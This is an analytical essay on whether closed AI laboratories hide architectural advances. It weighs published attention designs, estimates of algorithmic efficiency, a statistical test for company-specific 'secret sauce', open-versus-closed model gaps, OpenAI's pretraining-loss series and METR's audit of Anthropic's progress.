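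Newer versions reduce this problem by removing what the matrix already holds for a given key before adding the new value, and by letting old contents fade. Researchers at MIT and Nvidia published one such design, Gated DeltaNet, in December 2024. Alibaba adopted it in Qwen3-Next in September 2025, and the Chinese company Moonshot used a refined version in Kimi Linear the following month. Both models are hybrids with one full-attention layer, which can still look up exact details, for every three linear layers, so only a quarter of the layers need a growing cache.

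Moonshot's evidence is the stronger of the two. It trained a hybrid and a full-attention model of the same size (48 billion parameters, with 3 billion active) on the same 1.4 trillion tokens with the same recipe. The hybrid scored higher overall and generated text up to six times as fast at a context length of one million tokens. If the result holds at larger sizes, the hybrid improves both quality and inference speed, which is rare among recent changes to the transformer.

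Alibaba reported that the base model of Qwen3-Next outperformed its own Qwen3-32B for less than a tenth of the training cost, and that it processed texts longer than 32,000 tokens more than ten times as fast. But Qwen3-32B uses all of its parameters for each token, while Qwen3-Next is a mixture of experts that uses about 3 billion of its 80 billion, and it also adds multi-token prediction and other changes. Much of the saving in training would have occurred with ordinary attention. Alibaba said its experiments favored a three-to-one mixture over either type of layer alone, but the comparison with Qwen3-32B does not isolate the effect of that mixture.

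Another Chinese company, MiniMax, moved in the opposite direction, building its M1 model on linear attention but returning to full attention for M2 in October 2025. Its engineers explained that the linear layers had seemed fine on standard tests, but larger models that used them were weaker at multi-step reasoning. Few laboratories report such reversals. Moonshot's result may likewise not hold at the frontier, where models are much larger than the one it built.

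| Change | Main gain | Controlled comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Latent attention (DeepSeek, 2024) | Memory in inference | Yes, but not of the positional key alone |
| Small and shared experts (DeepSeek, 2024) | Computation for a given quality | Yes, in small models |
| Bias for load balancing (DeepSeek, 2024) | Quality | Yes, at two sizes |
| Multi-token prediction (DeepSeek, 2024) | Quality and speed of generation | Yes, without counting the added training time |
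| Sparse attention (DeepSeek, 2025) | Inference on long texts | Partly: same starting weights, more training |
| Linear hybrid (Moonshot, 2025) | Inference on long texts, some quality | Yes, at one modest size |
| Linear hybrid (Alibaba, 2025) | Training and inference | Headline figures combine several changes |

Architectural research has clearly continued where outsiders can observe it. Most of these changes, however, make it more efficient to run a model or handle long texts, and only a few reduce the computation needed to train a model to a given quality. The estimates of slow progress by Byrnes and by Gundlach and colleagues mainly concern training computation, so they can be roughly right even though attention layers changed considerably between 2020 and 2026. Developers also have more reason to work on inference now, because reasoning models generate thousands of tokens for a single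 answer and the resources needed for each token depend on the cache.

Developers were slower to adopt new architectures than to invent them. According to Raschka, the top model on the public leaderboard LM Arena that was not purely a transformer ranked 22nd in August 2025. The open record therefore fits his and Skarupke's view that the transformer remained the base. But Kimi Linear and Qwen3-Next replaced three-quarters of the full-attention layers, which is more than a minor change.

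### Whether closed laboratories already had these ideas

A closed laboratory might have found latent attention or sparse attention years before DeepSeek without publishing it. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model comparable to OpenAI's o1, with a paper on R1's training. The best-known claim of an earlier, unpublished discovery followed, when Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, posted on X that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas that OpenAI had found on its way to o1.

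Chen was talking about training, not architecture. DeepSeek built R1 on the existing V3 network and changed how it was trained. In its reinforcement learning method, the model writes a group of answers to one question, and the training compares each answer's score with the group's average. If one answer in four is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25, and training makes the correct answer more likely and the others less likely. The network's layers and connections stay the same, so Chen's statement is no evidence that OpenAI had hidden an architectural technique like latent attention.

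Even as a claim about reasoning, Chen's statement is hard to assess, because he did not say which ideas the companies shared or when OpenAI had found them. He also had an incentive to make it, since Nvidia's share price had just fallen by about 17% in a day and many commentators were asking whether American laboratories had lost their lead. However, OpenAI had launched a preview of o1 in September 2024, four months before R1, and customers could see that it reasoned at length before it answered. This is evidence that OpenAI had the general approach first, though it does not show that the two companies used the same algorithm.

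A similar claim about architecture would have less evidence to support it. A smaller cache does not change what a model writes, and customers would notice it only through a lower price or a longer context window, which a company can also achieve by other means. If an AI company says it already knew a method that a competitor has just published, outsiders should give the claim little weight unless the company, like GCHQ, can produce dated evidence, which could be code that an auditor has examined.

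Evidence from closed laboratories suggests, if anything, that they were not already using latent attention, DeepSeek's method for handling the cache. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that V3 contained genuine innovations, and he singled out its handling of the cache and its use of mixtures of experts. He had reasons to play the company down, and he argued in the same essay that V3 was roughly what one would expect from the general fall in costs. It would have been odd for him to praise the cache as particularly innovative if Anthropic had been using the same method for years, although he may have meant only that it was new to the public. OpenAI left latent attention out of gpt-oss fifteen months after DeepSeek had published it, although using it would no longer have revealed a secret. Its engineers may have found that attention windows and shared keys worked as well.

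What open laboratories publish also limits how much closed ones can still be hiding. If OpenAI did have latent attention before May 2024, it lost that advantage when DeepSeek described the technique. The remaining secrets must be ideas that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and the universities have all either missed or chosen not to publish. Most likely, the benefits of these ideas appear only in training runs larger than any of these groups can afford.

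## What efficiency estimates show without knowing the architecture

A company's secret methods can still show up in its models' performance. Suppose one company trains a model with 10²⁴ operations, and a year later another company's model gets the same test score with a third as many. Training has become three times as efficient, and outsiders can tell this from just the models' release dates, training compute and scores, without knowing what changed or whether anyone published it.

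An efficiency estimate alone cannot show whether the architecture improved, because cleaner text, a better optimizer or a larger model used as a teacher would also make training more efficient. The estimate is most useful as a rough upper limit on architecture's contribution. If all changes together made training three times as efficient, architecture probably contributed no more than a threefold gain. This limit applies only to training, so it leaves out savings in running a model, such as those from DeepSeek's compressed cache.

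### Estimates for 2012 to 2023

The most cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected results for more than 400 models on three standard bodies of text. They could use only the 231 models for which they knew the date, the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the error in predicting the next token. Most of the data came from about 200 published papers.

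"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates efficiency gains by fitting a formula for a model's loss. The paper's preferred formula is A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The paper assumes that better methods make each parameter and each token count for more by a fixed percentage every year, so the fit shows how quickly N and D can shrink without raising the loss. It estimates that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is an efficiency gain of about 2.7-fold a year.

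The trend implies an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, though the team saw no gain that large in its data. The team credited the transformer with a gain of about 7.2-fold, roughly a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale. The estimated rate of progress was slightly higher after the start of 2018 than before, which counts against a general stagnation of methods in those years, but the data were too sparse to reveal a moderate change.

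This estimate can reflect undisclosed methods, but only those used in models whose size and training data are public. If DeepMind used an unpublished technique in Gopher, which is in the dataset, the technique would have raised the measured rate. An unpublished technique in GPT-4 could not have, because OpenAI withheld the figures needed for the calculation. Ho and colleagues also could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text.

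A more serious weakness is that their formula treats all laboratories as equally good at any given date, although some have better methods and data than others. If the best laboratories also train the largest models, the fit can attribute the effect of compute to methods, or the reverse. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, the paper's joint first author, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026.

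### How growing compute can look like invention

The experiments that found small gains from most refinements also suggest another explanation for the 22,000-fold figure. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text one token at a time and carries a memory forward, at several sizes from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. They compared how the loss of each fell as they used more compute.

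The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The team extended both curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, moving from the LSTM to an early transformer cut the compute needed 352-fold. The 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training text cut it another 3.7-fold, and the remaining refinements together cut it 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these reductions come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

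If a method helps more at larger scale, measured efficiency can rise without any new ideas. For example, a method invented in 2017 might need a tenth of the compute of an older method at 2018 budgets and a hundredth at 2023 budgets. Measured against the older method, efficiency appears to have grown tenfold in five years, although developers only bought more chips. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example. As budgets grow, a transformer with a mixture of experts gains about 63% a year over an LSTM. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold, so that comparison shows no progress.

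Studies that pool small, old models with large, new ones are open to this error, so a high rate of efficiency improvement in such a study is weak evidence that laboratories kept inventing things, publicly or secretly. Comparing models with the same score avoids the problem, because buying more chips does not reduce the compute needed to reach a given score.

The 352-fold figure is uncertain. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the team extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. The team reports that the two large transitions still account for most of the gain if the difference in slope between the two curves is 25% larger or smaller. But LSTMs have received much less tuning than transformers at large scale, and better settings could narrow the gap.

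The experiments did not depend on what closed laboratories disclose, but covered only publicly known methods. Their total efficiency gain is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. Secret methods could in principle explain part of the difference, but so could better data, better tokenizers or errors in either number. The 22,000-fold estimate also came from models with published specifications, so it offers little reason to attribute the difference to hidden architecture.

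### A statistical test for secret methods

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked directly for company-specific advantages. They collected the training compute and MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. MMLU-Pro is a broad multiple-choice test. They excluded reasoning models because they did not know how much compute those models use while answering.

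They converted each score p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and fitted the following equation:

log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder

Ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, enough to raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%. The period effect is the improvement that all developers shared. The company effect, or developer fixed effect, is how much better a company's models score than small developers' models with the same compute in the same period. The remainder is specific to each model.

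A company effect can also be expressed as compute. A small developer could match DeepSeek's effect of 0.28 by using 10^(0.28/0.79), or about 2.3, times as much compute. Matching Microsoft's effect of 1.41 would take about 60 times as much, and Nvidia's effect is slightly larger. Estimating these effects is the closest outsiders have come to a direct test for secret methods, because an undisclosed technique that a company used throughout the period would raise its effect.

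However, the largest effects are for companies that are among the less secretive about their methods. Microsoft and Nvidia publish the weights of many of their small models, so anyone can inspect the architecture. Microsoft is known for training its Phi models on synthetic text, and Nvidia makes some of its small models by removing parts of larger ones and training what remains to imitate the original. Mertens and colleagues count all of this as "secret sauce", along with better data, fine-tuning and engineering, so a 60-fold advantage doesn't imply a better architecture.

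The test is imprecise for the companies at the center of the debate. The estimated effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI correspond to advantages of roughly 9- to 13-fold over small developers, but their standard errors are nearly as large as the effects. With the effect of compute held fixed, an approximate 95% interval for OpenAI's advantage runs from 0.2-fold to more than 500-fold, which includes the possibility of no advantage.

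The test would also miss some unpublished ideas. If all the frontier laboratories adopted the same one in 2024, part of its effect would appear as shared progress. If only one laboratory adopted it, and only in its latest model, much of the gain would appear in the remainder. That remainder is large. Even within the same company, models at the 90th percentile are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, after adjusting for release date. Much of this variation probably has nothing to do with network design, because many models in the sample are differently fine-tuned versions of the same base model.

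Shared progress made compute 7.5 times as effective between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. The regression coefficients show that efficiency was already at about the same level in the middle period as in the last. This could indicate stagnation, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a further gain. Leading laboratories were also turning to reasoning models at the time, which the study excludes.

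At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance to compute. They compare Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period of their data, with GPT-4.5, the best model in the last. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. More compute added 2.9, shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between the two companies added 0.3, while a remainder specific to GPT-4.5 subtracted 1.3. By this estimate, compute could explain the whole improvement without any secret method.

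This result depends on how much compute GPT-4.5 used, which OpenAI has not disclosed. For large closed models, the researchers relied on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. They got similar results when they repeated the analysis without the 16 models that had these estimates. This makes their conclusions about language models in general more reliable, but excluding those models removes much of the evidence on the most secretive laboratories.

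### Why later estimates are higher

Estimates that cover more recent models tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. It assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the difference between the model's ability and the test's difficulty. Two models with no test in common can then be compared through other models that were given tests from both sets. Most tests soon become too easy, so the shared scale can track progress for longer than any one test. The paper's main method implies that training became about six times more efficient each year.

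The highest well-known figures come from a simpler method, which finds the model that reaches a given score with the least training compute at each date and fits a line to the results. Aaron Scher applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025 and found a median gain of 16-fold a year across score levels and a weighted average of nearly 60-fold. Epoch AI reports his overall guess as 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

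| Estimate | Evidence | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Prediction of text, 231 models | 2.7-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress only | One knowledge test, 809 models | About 3.5-fold |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | Scale built from 38 tests | 6-fold |
| Scher (2025) | Cheapest model at each score | 16- to 60-fold |
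| Anson Ho's best guess (2026) | Review of the evidence | 10-fold |

The last three estimates include at least some of the gains from post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. Post-training can greatly improve test scores while adding little to the recorded compute. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models improved as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have with ten times the pretraining compute. These models also use much more computation to answer each question, which the three estimates leave out.

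Scher's figures describe catching up with an existing model, which is easier than surpassing the best one. A developer that is catching up can train its model on the existing model's outputs, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model it imitated with about 3% of the training compute. Researchers usually count only the smaller model's compute, so distillation looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency, even though it would not have helped anyone build the larger model.

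The line-drawing method is also sensitive to a few unusual models. If the first model to reach a score used far more compute than it needed, the next ones look unusually efficient by comparison. At one score level, Scher's line implied a 30,000-fold efficiency gain per year. Because the method selects the models that used the least compute, it also tends to select those whose compute has been underestimated.

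Tadepalli cites cases in which the price of a fixed level of performance fell even faster, by 9- to 900-fold a year. These declines reflect cheaper hardware, changes in profit margins, and training small models for longer to reduce running costs. After adjusting for hardware, he finds that the algorithmic part is close to the pretraining estimate of 2.7-fold.

In contrast, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found surprisingly little change in the top scores that developers achieve with a given amount of pretraining compute. Using about 7,000 saved versions of models from 2022 to 2026, the researchers fitted a boundary for these scores to earlier models and checked it against later ones. The boundary held on four of six tests, with an error below 2%, but kept rising in mathematics. If efficiency had improved tenfold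 every year on every kind of task, the boundary should have risen on those four tests too, unless the scores were already near their maximum. Some of the fastest gains may therefore be specific to subjects that developers trained for.

Anson Ho guesses that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. He notes that this seems odd because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs, yet tenfold annual gains over the almost six years between them would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient. He suspects that most of the gain comes from better data and much of the rest from methods whose benefits grow with scale.

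The comparison is also evidence against hidden architecture as the general explanation for fast progress. The designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are both public, so an undisclosed layer cannot explain why the newer model is so much more efficient. A high rate of efficiency improvement at a closed laboratory would therefore not by itself suggest a better architecture.

### The gap between open and closed models

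The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which uses the scale from the 2025 paper. Epoch AI had earlier put the average at three months. If training becomes ten times as efficient each year, four months of progress makes it about 2.2 times as efficient. An undisclosed method that made training ten times as efficient would likely have given closed laboratories a longer lead.

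In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument. They divide the period since 2022 into three eras, choose tests suited to each, and measure how long open models took to match the closed model that began the era. An open model took about 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, and Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. They conclude that "nothing stays secret forever", because other laboratories work out the leader's advances and copy them.

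The length of the gap depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months in a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Developers can also train for well-known public tests, which would make their models look closer to the frontier than they are in ordinary use. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work.

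Distillation is the main reason a short gap doesn't rule out valuable secrets. A developer who trains on a closed model's answers can reproduce many of its abilities without learning how its owner built it. Suppose OpenAI found an architecture that halved the cost of training a strong reasoning model. A rival could use that model's answers to teach an ordinary transformer and match its scores within months. The architecture would remain secret, and OpenAI would still have the cost advantage when it trained its next model.

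The gap is also measured from release, which can come long after a laboratory has finished training. For GPT-4 the delay was 218 days, according to Cloutier and colleagues, so a rival that matched it four months after launch would have done so about 11 months after OpenAI finished training it. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V3.2 came within a point of OpenAI's o3 in December 2025, less than eight months after o3's release but almost a year after OpenAI first announced it. The comparison also excludes models that companies never release.

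Unequal compute makes the gap harder to interpret. If a closed company used far more compute than its open rival, that explains some of its lead, and secret methods explain less. Epoch AI's estimates support this explanation: GPT-5 used about 16 times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3.2 and scored only 3.5 points higher. But a closed company might also train a fairly small model that is cheap to serve and rely on better methods to keep it competitive. It could then have a small lead in performance but a large lead in efficiency, and nobody outside the company could tell without knowing how much compute it had used.

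The argument from the gap therefore shows only that closed laboratories are unlikely to have methods that keep their released models far ahead of everyone else's for years. They might still have methods that make training much cheaper or reduce the cost of running a model, or methods they have not yet used in a product.

### What a wrong compute figure does to an estimate

All the statistical studies of existing models require figures for how much compute developers used. Anyone can calculate this if the developer publishes the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as OpenAI did for GPT-3, but developers publish neither number for most closed models. Epoch AI's table gives no training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It gives figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4, from the summer of 2025, but labels both "speculative".

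Errors in these figures matter most when the models came out close together. Grok 4 scored 147.4 on Epoch AI's index in July 2025, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 in December. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5.0 × 10²⁶ operations and DeepSeek 4.2 × 10²⁴. If the two models are about equally capable, the compute needed for that performance fell 119-fold in 145 days. Converting this to a yearly rate means raising it to the power of 365/145, or about 2.5, which magnifies any error in it.

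| Compute assumed for Grok 4 | Apparent gain in 145 days | Implied gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 × 10²⁶ (Epoch AI's estimate) | 119-fold | About 170,000-fold |
| 1.7 × 10²⁶ (a third of it) | 40-fold | About 11,000-fold |
| 5.0 × 10²⁵ (a tenth of it) | 12-fold | About 510-fold |

None of these yearly rates is believable, and the tenfold difference in the assumption changes the result more than 300-fold. Over five years, the same error would change the yearly rate only 1.6-fold. Estimates that cover long periods are therefore much more reliable, but they provide little information about what laboratories have done since they stopped publishing. The comparison would be doubtful even with perfect figures, because xAI may have used its chips inefficiently and DeepSeek may have learned from other companies' models.

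Overestimating a model's training compute can also hide a secret method that made the model more efficient. Mertens and colleagues estimate GPT-4.5's training compute at about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, a later model. On that estimate, GPT-4.5 looks very inefficient. Its remainder, measured relative to Llama 2 70B's, is −1.3, which is equivalent to wasting all but 1/44 of its compute.

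If OpenAI used a tenth as much compute, and the rest of the equation stays the same, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to 2.1 and the remainder rises to −0.5. GPT-4.5 then gets ten times as much out of each operation as the original analysis implies. The published scores are the same in both cases, so outsiders cannot tell from them which figure is right, but OpenAI knows how much compute it used.

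## What internal data and outside audits revealed

Laboratory staff know figures that outsiders have to guess, such as how much compute went into each model and how much each new method saved. For years the public learned about these figures mainly from remarks by executives and former employees. Two fuller accounts appeared in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data, and OpenAI published a series of its own pretraining losses. Both accounts suggest that progress sped up in 2026, and neither attributes this to a new architecture.

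### Insiders on compute multipliers

In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei explains that a compute multiplier of two lets a company reach 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million. The fourfold annual gain he guesses at does not require large discoveries, because one twofold multiplier and four of 1.2, the size he considered most common, would produce it (2 × 1.2⁴ ≈ 4.1). A laboratory could keep up that pace for years without finding anything outsiders would call a new architecture.

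His definition of a multiplier also covers much more than architecture. It includes changes to the network's design and better ways of running a model on the same chips, and he adds that new hardware generations have the same effect. Even if the fourfold figure is right, architecture may account for very little of it.

Amodei's example assumes that a method saves the same fraction at every budget. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues contradict this assumption for some important methods. With one of these methods, a company might record the same idea as a twofold multiplier on a small run and a tenfold multiplier on a large run.

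As the head of a frontier laboratory, Amodei is better placed than most to know the true figures, but he was also arguing for a policy. DeepSeek had just come close to the best American models at lower cost, and he argued that this did not weaken the case for restricting chip exports to China. A fast general fall in costs supported that argument. He also runs a company that raises money on the strength of its research. His figure of 1.2 for the most common multipliers counts somewhat in his favor, since someone who only wanted to impress investors would probably have chosen a larger number. Without a dated list of methods, outsiders cannot check whether his total counts some savings twice, as Byrnes suspects.

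Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that progress at the frontier is hard to measure because laboratories do not publish their internal results. He was right about this, but it also means that outsiders cannot use those results to test his own forecast of very rapid progress. The missing data justify wide error bars in both directions rather than an assumption that the hidden results are impressive.

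### OpenAI's pretraining losses

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Pachocki, reports the log-perplexity of several of the company's models. The test measures how well each model predicts internal code that OpenAI kept out of training. OpenAI used internal code in a similar way in 2023, when it predicted GPT-4's final loss from small models.

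Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over all the tokens in a test, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. If a model gives three successive correct tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the three terms are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30. The average is 1.03, and most of it comes from the low probability given to the third token.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on this test and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's recent models are below 0.8, and Pachocki writes that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the mathematical model. (This is e raised to the power of minus the log-perplexity.)

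Most of the other values appear only on a plot. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, reads it as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model whose loss was close to that of the much later GPT-5.5. Losses began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and were much lower by GPT-6.2, and an unreleased model has a still lower loss.

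Mowshowitz infers that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Compute figures, which OpenAI did not disclose, would be needed to support the stronger claim that it had no important pretraining ideas in those years, as a supporter of the stagnation claim might argue.

### How a flat loss can hide rising efficiency

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss by fitting the curve L = aCᵇ + c, where C is the training compute. A method that makes each operation e times as effective has the same effect on loss as multiplying C by e, so two models have the same loss whenever e × C is the same for both. OpenAI's methods had become ten times as efficient if the base model behind GPT-5.2 matched GPT-4's loss with a tenth of the compute, and less efficient if it needed three times the compute, at least for predicting the code used to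 measure the loss.

OpenAI had a strong reason to aim for the same loss at lower cost, because hundreds of millions of people were using its models. Erdil's estimate that GPT-4o was about an eighth the size of GPT-4 fits this explanation. But training compute depends on the amount of text as well as the number of parameters, so a model an eighth the size trained on eight times as much text would have used as much compute as GPT-4. If GPT-4 was close to the best balance of size and text, a model so far from that balance should have had a higher loss under the same methods. Equal losses would then imply some progress in methods, though not a tenfold gain. GPT-4.5's loss also suggests that OpenAI could lower the loss by training a larger model, and usually chose not to.

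The steep fall in loss in 2026 is just as hard to interpret, since extra compute lowers loss even without new ideas. OpenAI attributes the fall mostly to long-term investment in research and compute and less to automation, although AI systems have already contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. It does not say how much came from research rather than compute. Astra's reported recurrent depth might have contributed, but OpenAI has not linked it to the lower losses.

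The qualification "long-term" matters because researchers can test an idea in small models for years before their company risks it in an expensive training run. Some of the ideas behind the 2026 fall may therefore date from the years when the losses were flat. The series records when better methods and larger budgets reached OpenAI's models, which could be long after the methods were discovered.

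Outsiders cannot convert the fall in loss into even an approximate efficiency gain, because they do not know the floor. The floor, the constant c in the formula, is the loss that no model could remove because some of the code is unpredictable. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 eliminates 16% of the removable loss if the floor is zero, 37% if it is 0.5, and 71% if it is 0.7. Pachocki says that OpenAI does not know the floor either, and expects that as models approach it, smaller improvements in perplexity will bring larger gains in intelligence.

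### Doubts about the measurement

Mowshowitz also reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how the tokenizer divides the text. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and GPT-4 scores 0.91, for a total loss of 910. If the new tokenizer divides the same file into 950 longer tokens, a model that predicts it equally well would score 910/950, or about 0.96. A new model that scored 0.91 would look no better than GPT-4, but its total loss would be about 5% lower.

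An uncorrected change of this kind could therefore have hidden a modest improvement during the flat period, but it could not explain the fall in 2026 if OpenAI kept the new tokenizer. The usual correction is to divide the total loss by the file's size in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. A total loss of 910, measured with natural logarithms, is about 1,313 bits. For a 4,000-byte file, that is 0.33 bits per byte under either tokenizer.

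The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the plot's shape is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. A small set affects comparisons between models less than the absolute figures, because every model is tested on the same code. If the sample happens to be easy, all the losses are too low, but the differences between them change less.

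Testing on code is a more serious problem for the stagnation debate. OpenAI warns that code prediction is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. A developer can lower the loss on code by adding more or better code to the training data, without changing the architecture. If the test set includes code written by OpenAI's own models, later models trained on similar output would also predict it unusually well.

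Perplexity also does not capture much of what made recent models more capable. Pachocki points out that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its perplexity. Perplexity does not measure how efficiently a model runs either, so the plot would still be flat even if OpenAI had completely redesigned its attention layers between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 to save memory.

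### Microsoft's result on the same test

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, soon reported that the company's MAI-2 base model had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces. He said this was in the same range as the figure for the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated before its release in June 2026. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so the figures are directly comparable.

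This is the first direct comparison of pretraining loss between two such companies on private data, and it suggests that OpenAI was only months ahead of Microsoft in pretraining. But it is weak evidence about secrecy, because Microsoft is a longtime partner of OpenAI and may have learned methods that other rivals lack. Suleyman calls Microsoft's access to the test set "a special case". Equal loss also doesn't imply equal efficiency, since Microsoft might have used several times as much compute.

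The comparison would be more informative if a company with no ties to OpenAI ran the same test and published its training compute. Suleyman expects industry-wide comparisons to need different test sets and figures in bits per byte. Even then, the result would measure everything that affects pretraining, including the quality of the text.

### Whether simple ideas remain

In OpenAI's post, Pachocki also writes that deep learning researchers have a long history of missing simple insights for years, and that AI systems could find many fundamental improvements to pretraining as early as 2027. If he is right, the field has not been fished out, and researchers have overlooked many easy ideas.

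He bases this on mathematics, where OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and solutions began to arrive in quick succession once it switched to the model with a loss of about 0.76. The analogy is imperfect, as he partly concedes, because deep learning relies more on experiments. A mathematician can check a proof without training anything, but an idea for a new attention layer may need several costly training runs to show whether it works at scale. His prediction is speculation, though informed by access to unpublished results, and it does not show whether OpenAI has already found such ideas.

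### METR's access to Anthropic

The strongest outside check on a frontier laboratory so far is METR's audit of Anthropic. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their report on 5 November. They wanted to know how fast Anthropic's models were improving, how much of any acceleration came from the use of AI in research, and whether anything was likely to slow it down.

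They saw records that no outsider had seen before. According to the summary that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic showed them:

- test scores for internal models
- historical data on the efficiency of pretraining and reinforcement learning
- measures of training compute in many areas
- the company's use of its chips and data
- staff numbers, and which people had contributed which advances

METR also held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic turned down a small number of requests for information.

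Records like these could test Amodei's fourfold guess. A list of advances with names attached would also help an auditor detect double counting, if Anthropic's staff had divided the credit correctly.

METR is partly independent of Anthropic. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It still needed Anthropic's cooperation, worked mainly with two of the company's researchers, and had agreed that Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information. Its finding is more credible because the team had not expected a large acceleration. Diminishing returns and the dependence on growing compute would make such an acceleration surprising, according to the opening of the report, which appears in German translation in uncutnews.ch's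 *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

### Growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate

METR found that Anthropic's scores on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic made about as much progress in the past year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025, according to a passage of the report in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

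METR's overall judgment is less precise than the calculation, whose interval covers only statistical uncertainty in the scores. Most of its team believe Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute kept growing and presumably kept improving the models, but the speedup at Anthropic must have come from other sources, such as algorithms, data, reinforcement learning or engineering.

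That progress may have accelerated by more than the headline figure. Suppose that before October 2025 training compute and its efficiency each tripled every year, so their product grew ninefold. If the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of that product, the product must grow by a factor of 9^1.9, or about 65, each year for the index to rise 1.9 times as fast. With compute still tripling, efficiency would have to rise nearly 22-fold a year, which is 2.8 times its earlier rate on a logarithmic scale. The starting figures are invented, but whenever total progress accelerates while one source continues at its old pace, the others have to accelerate by more than the total.

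"Efficiency" in this calculation includes everything except training compute, so the public version of the audit isolates the effect of architecture no better than the public efficiency estimates do.

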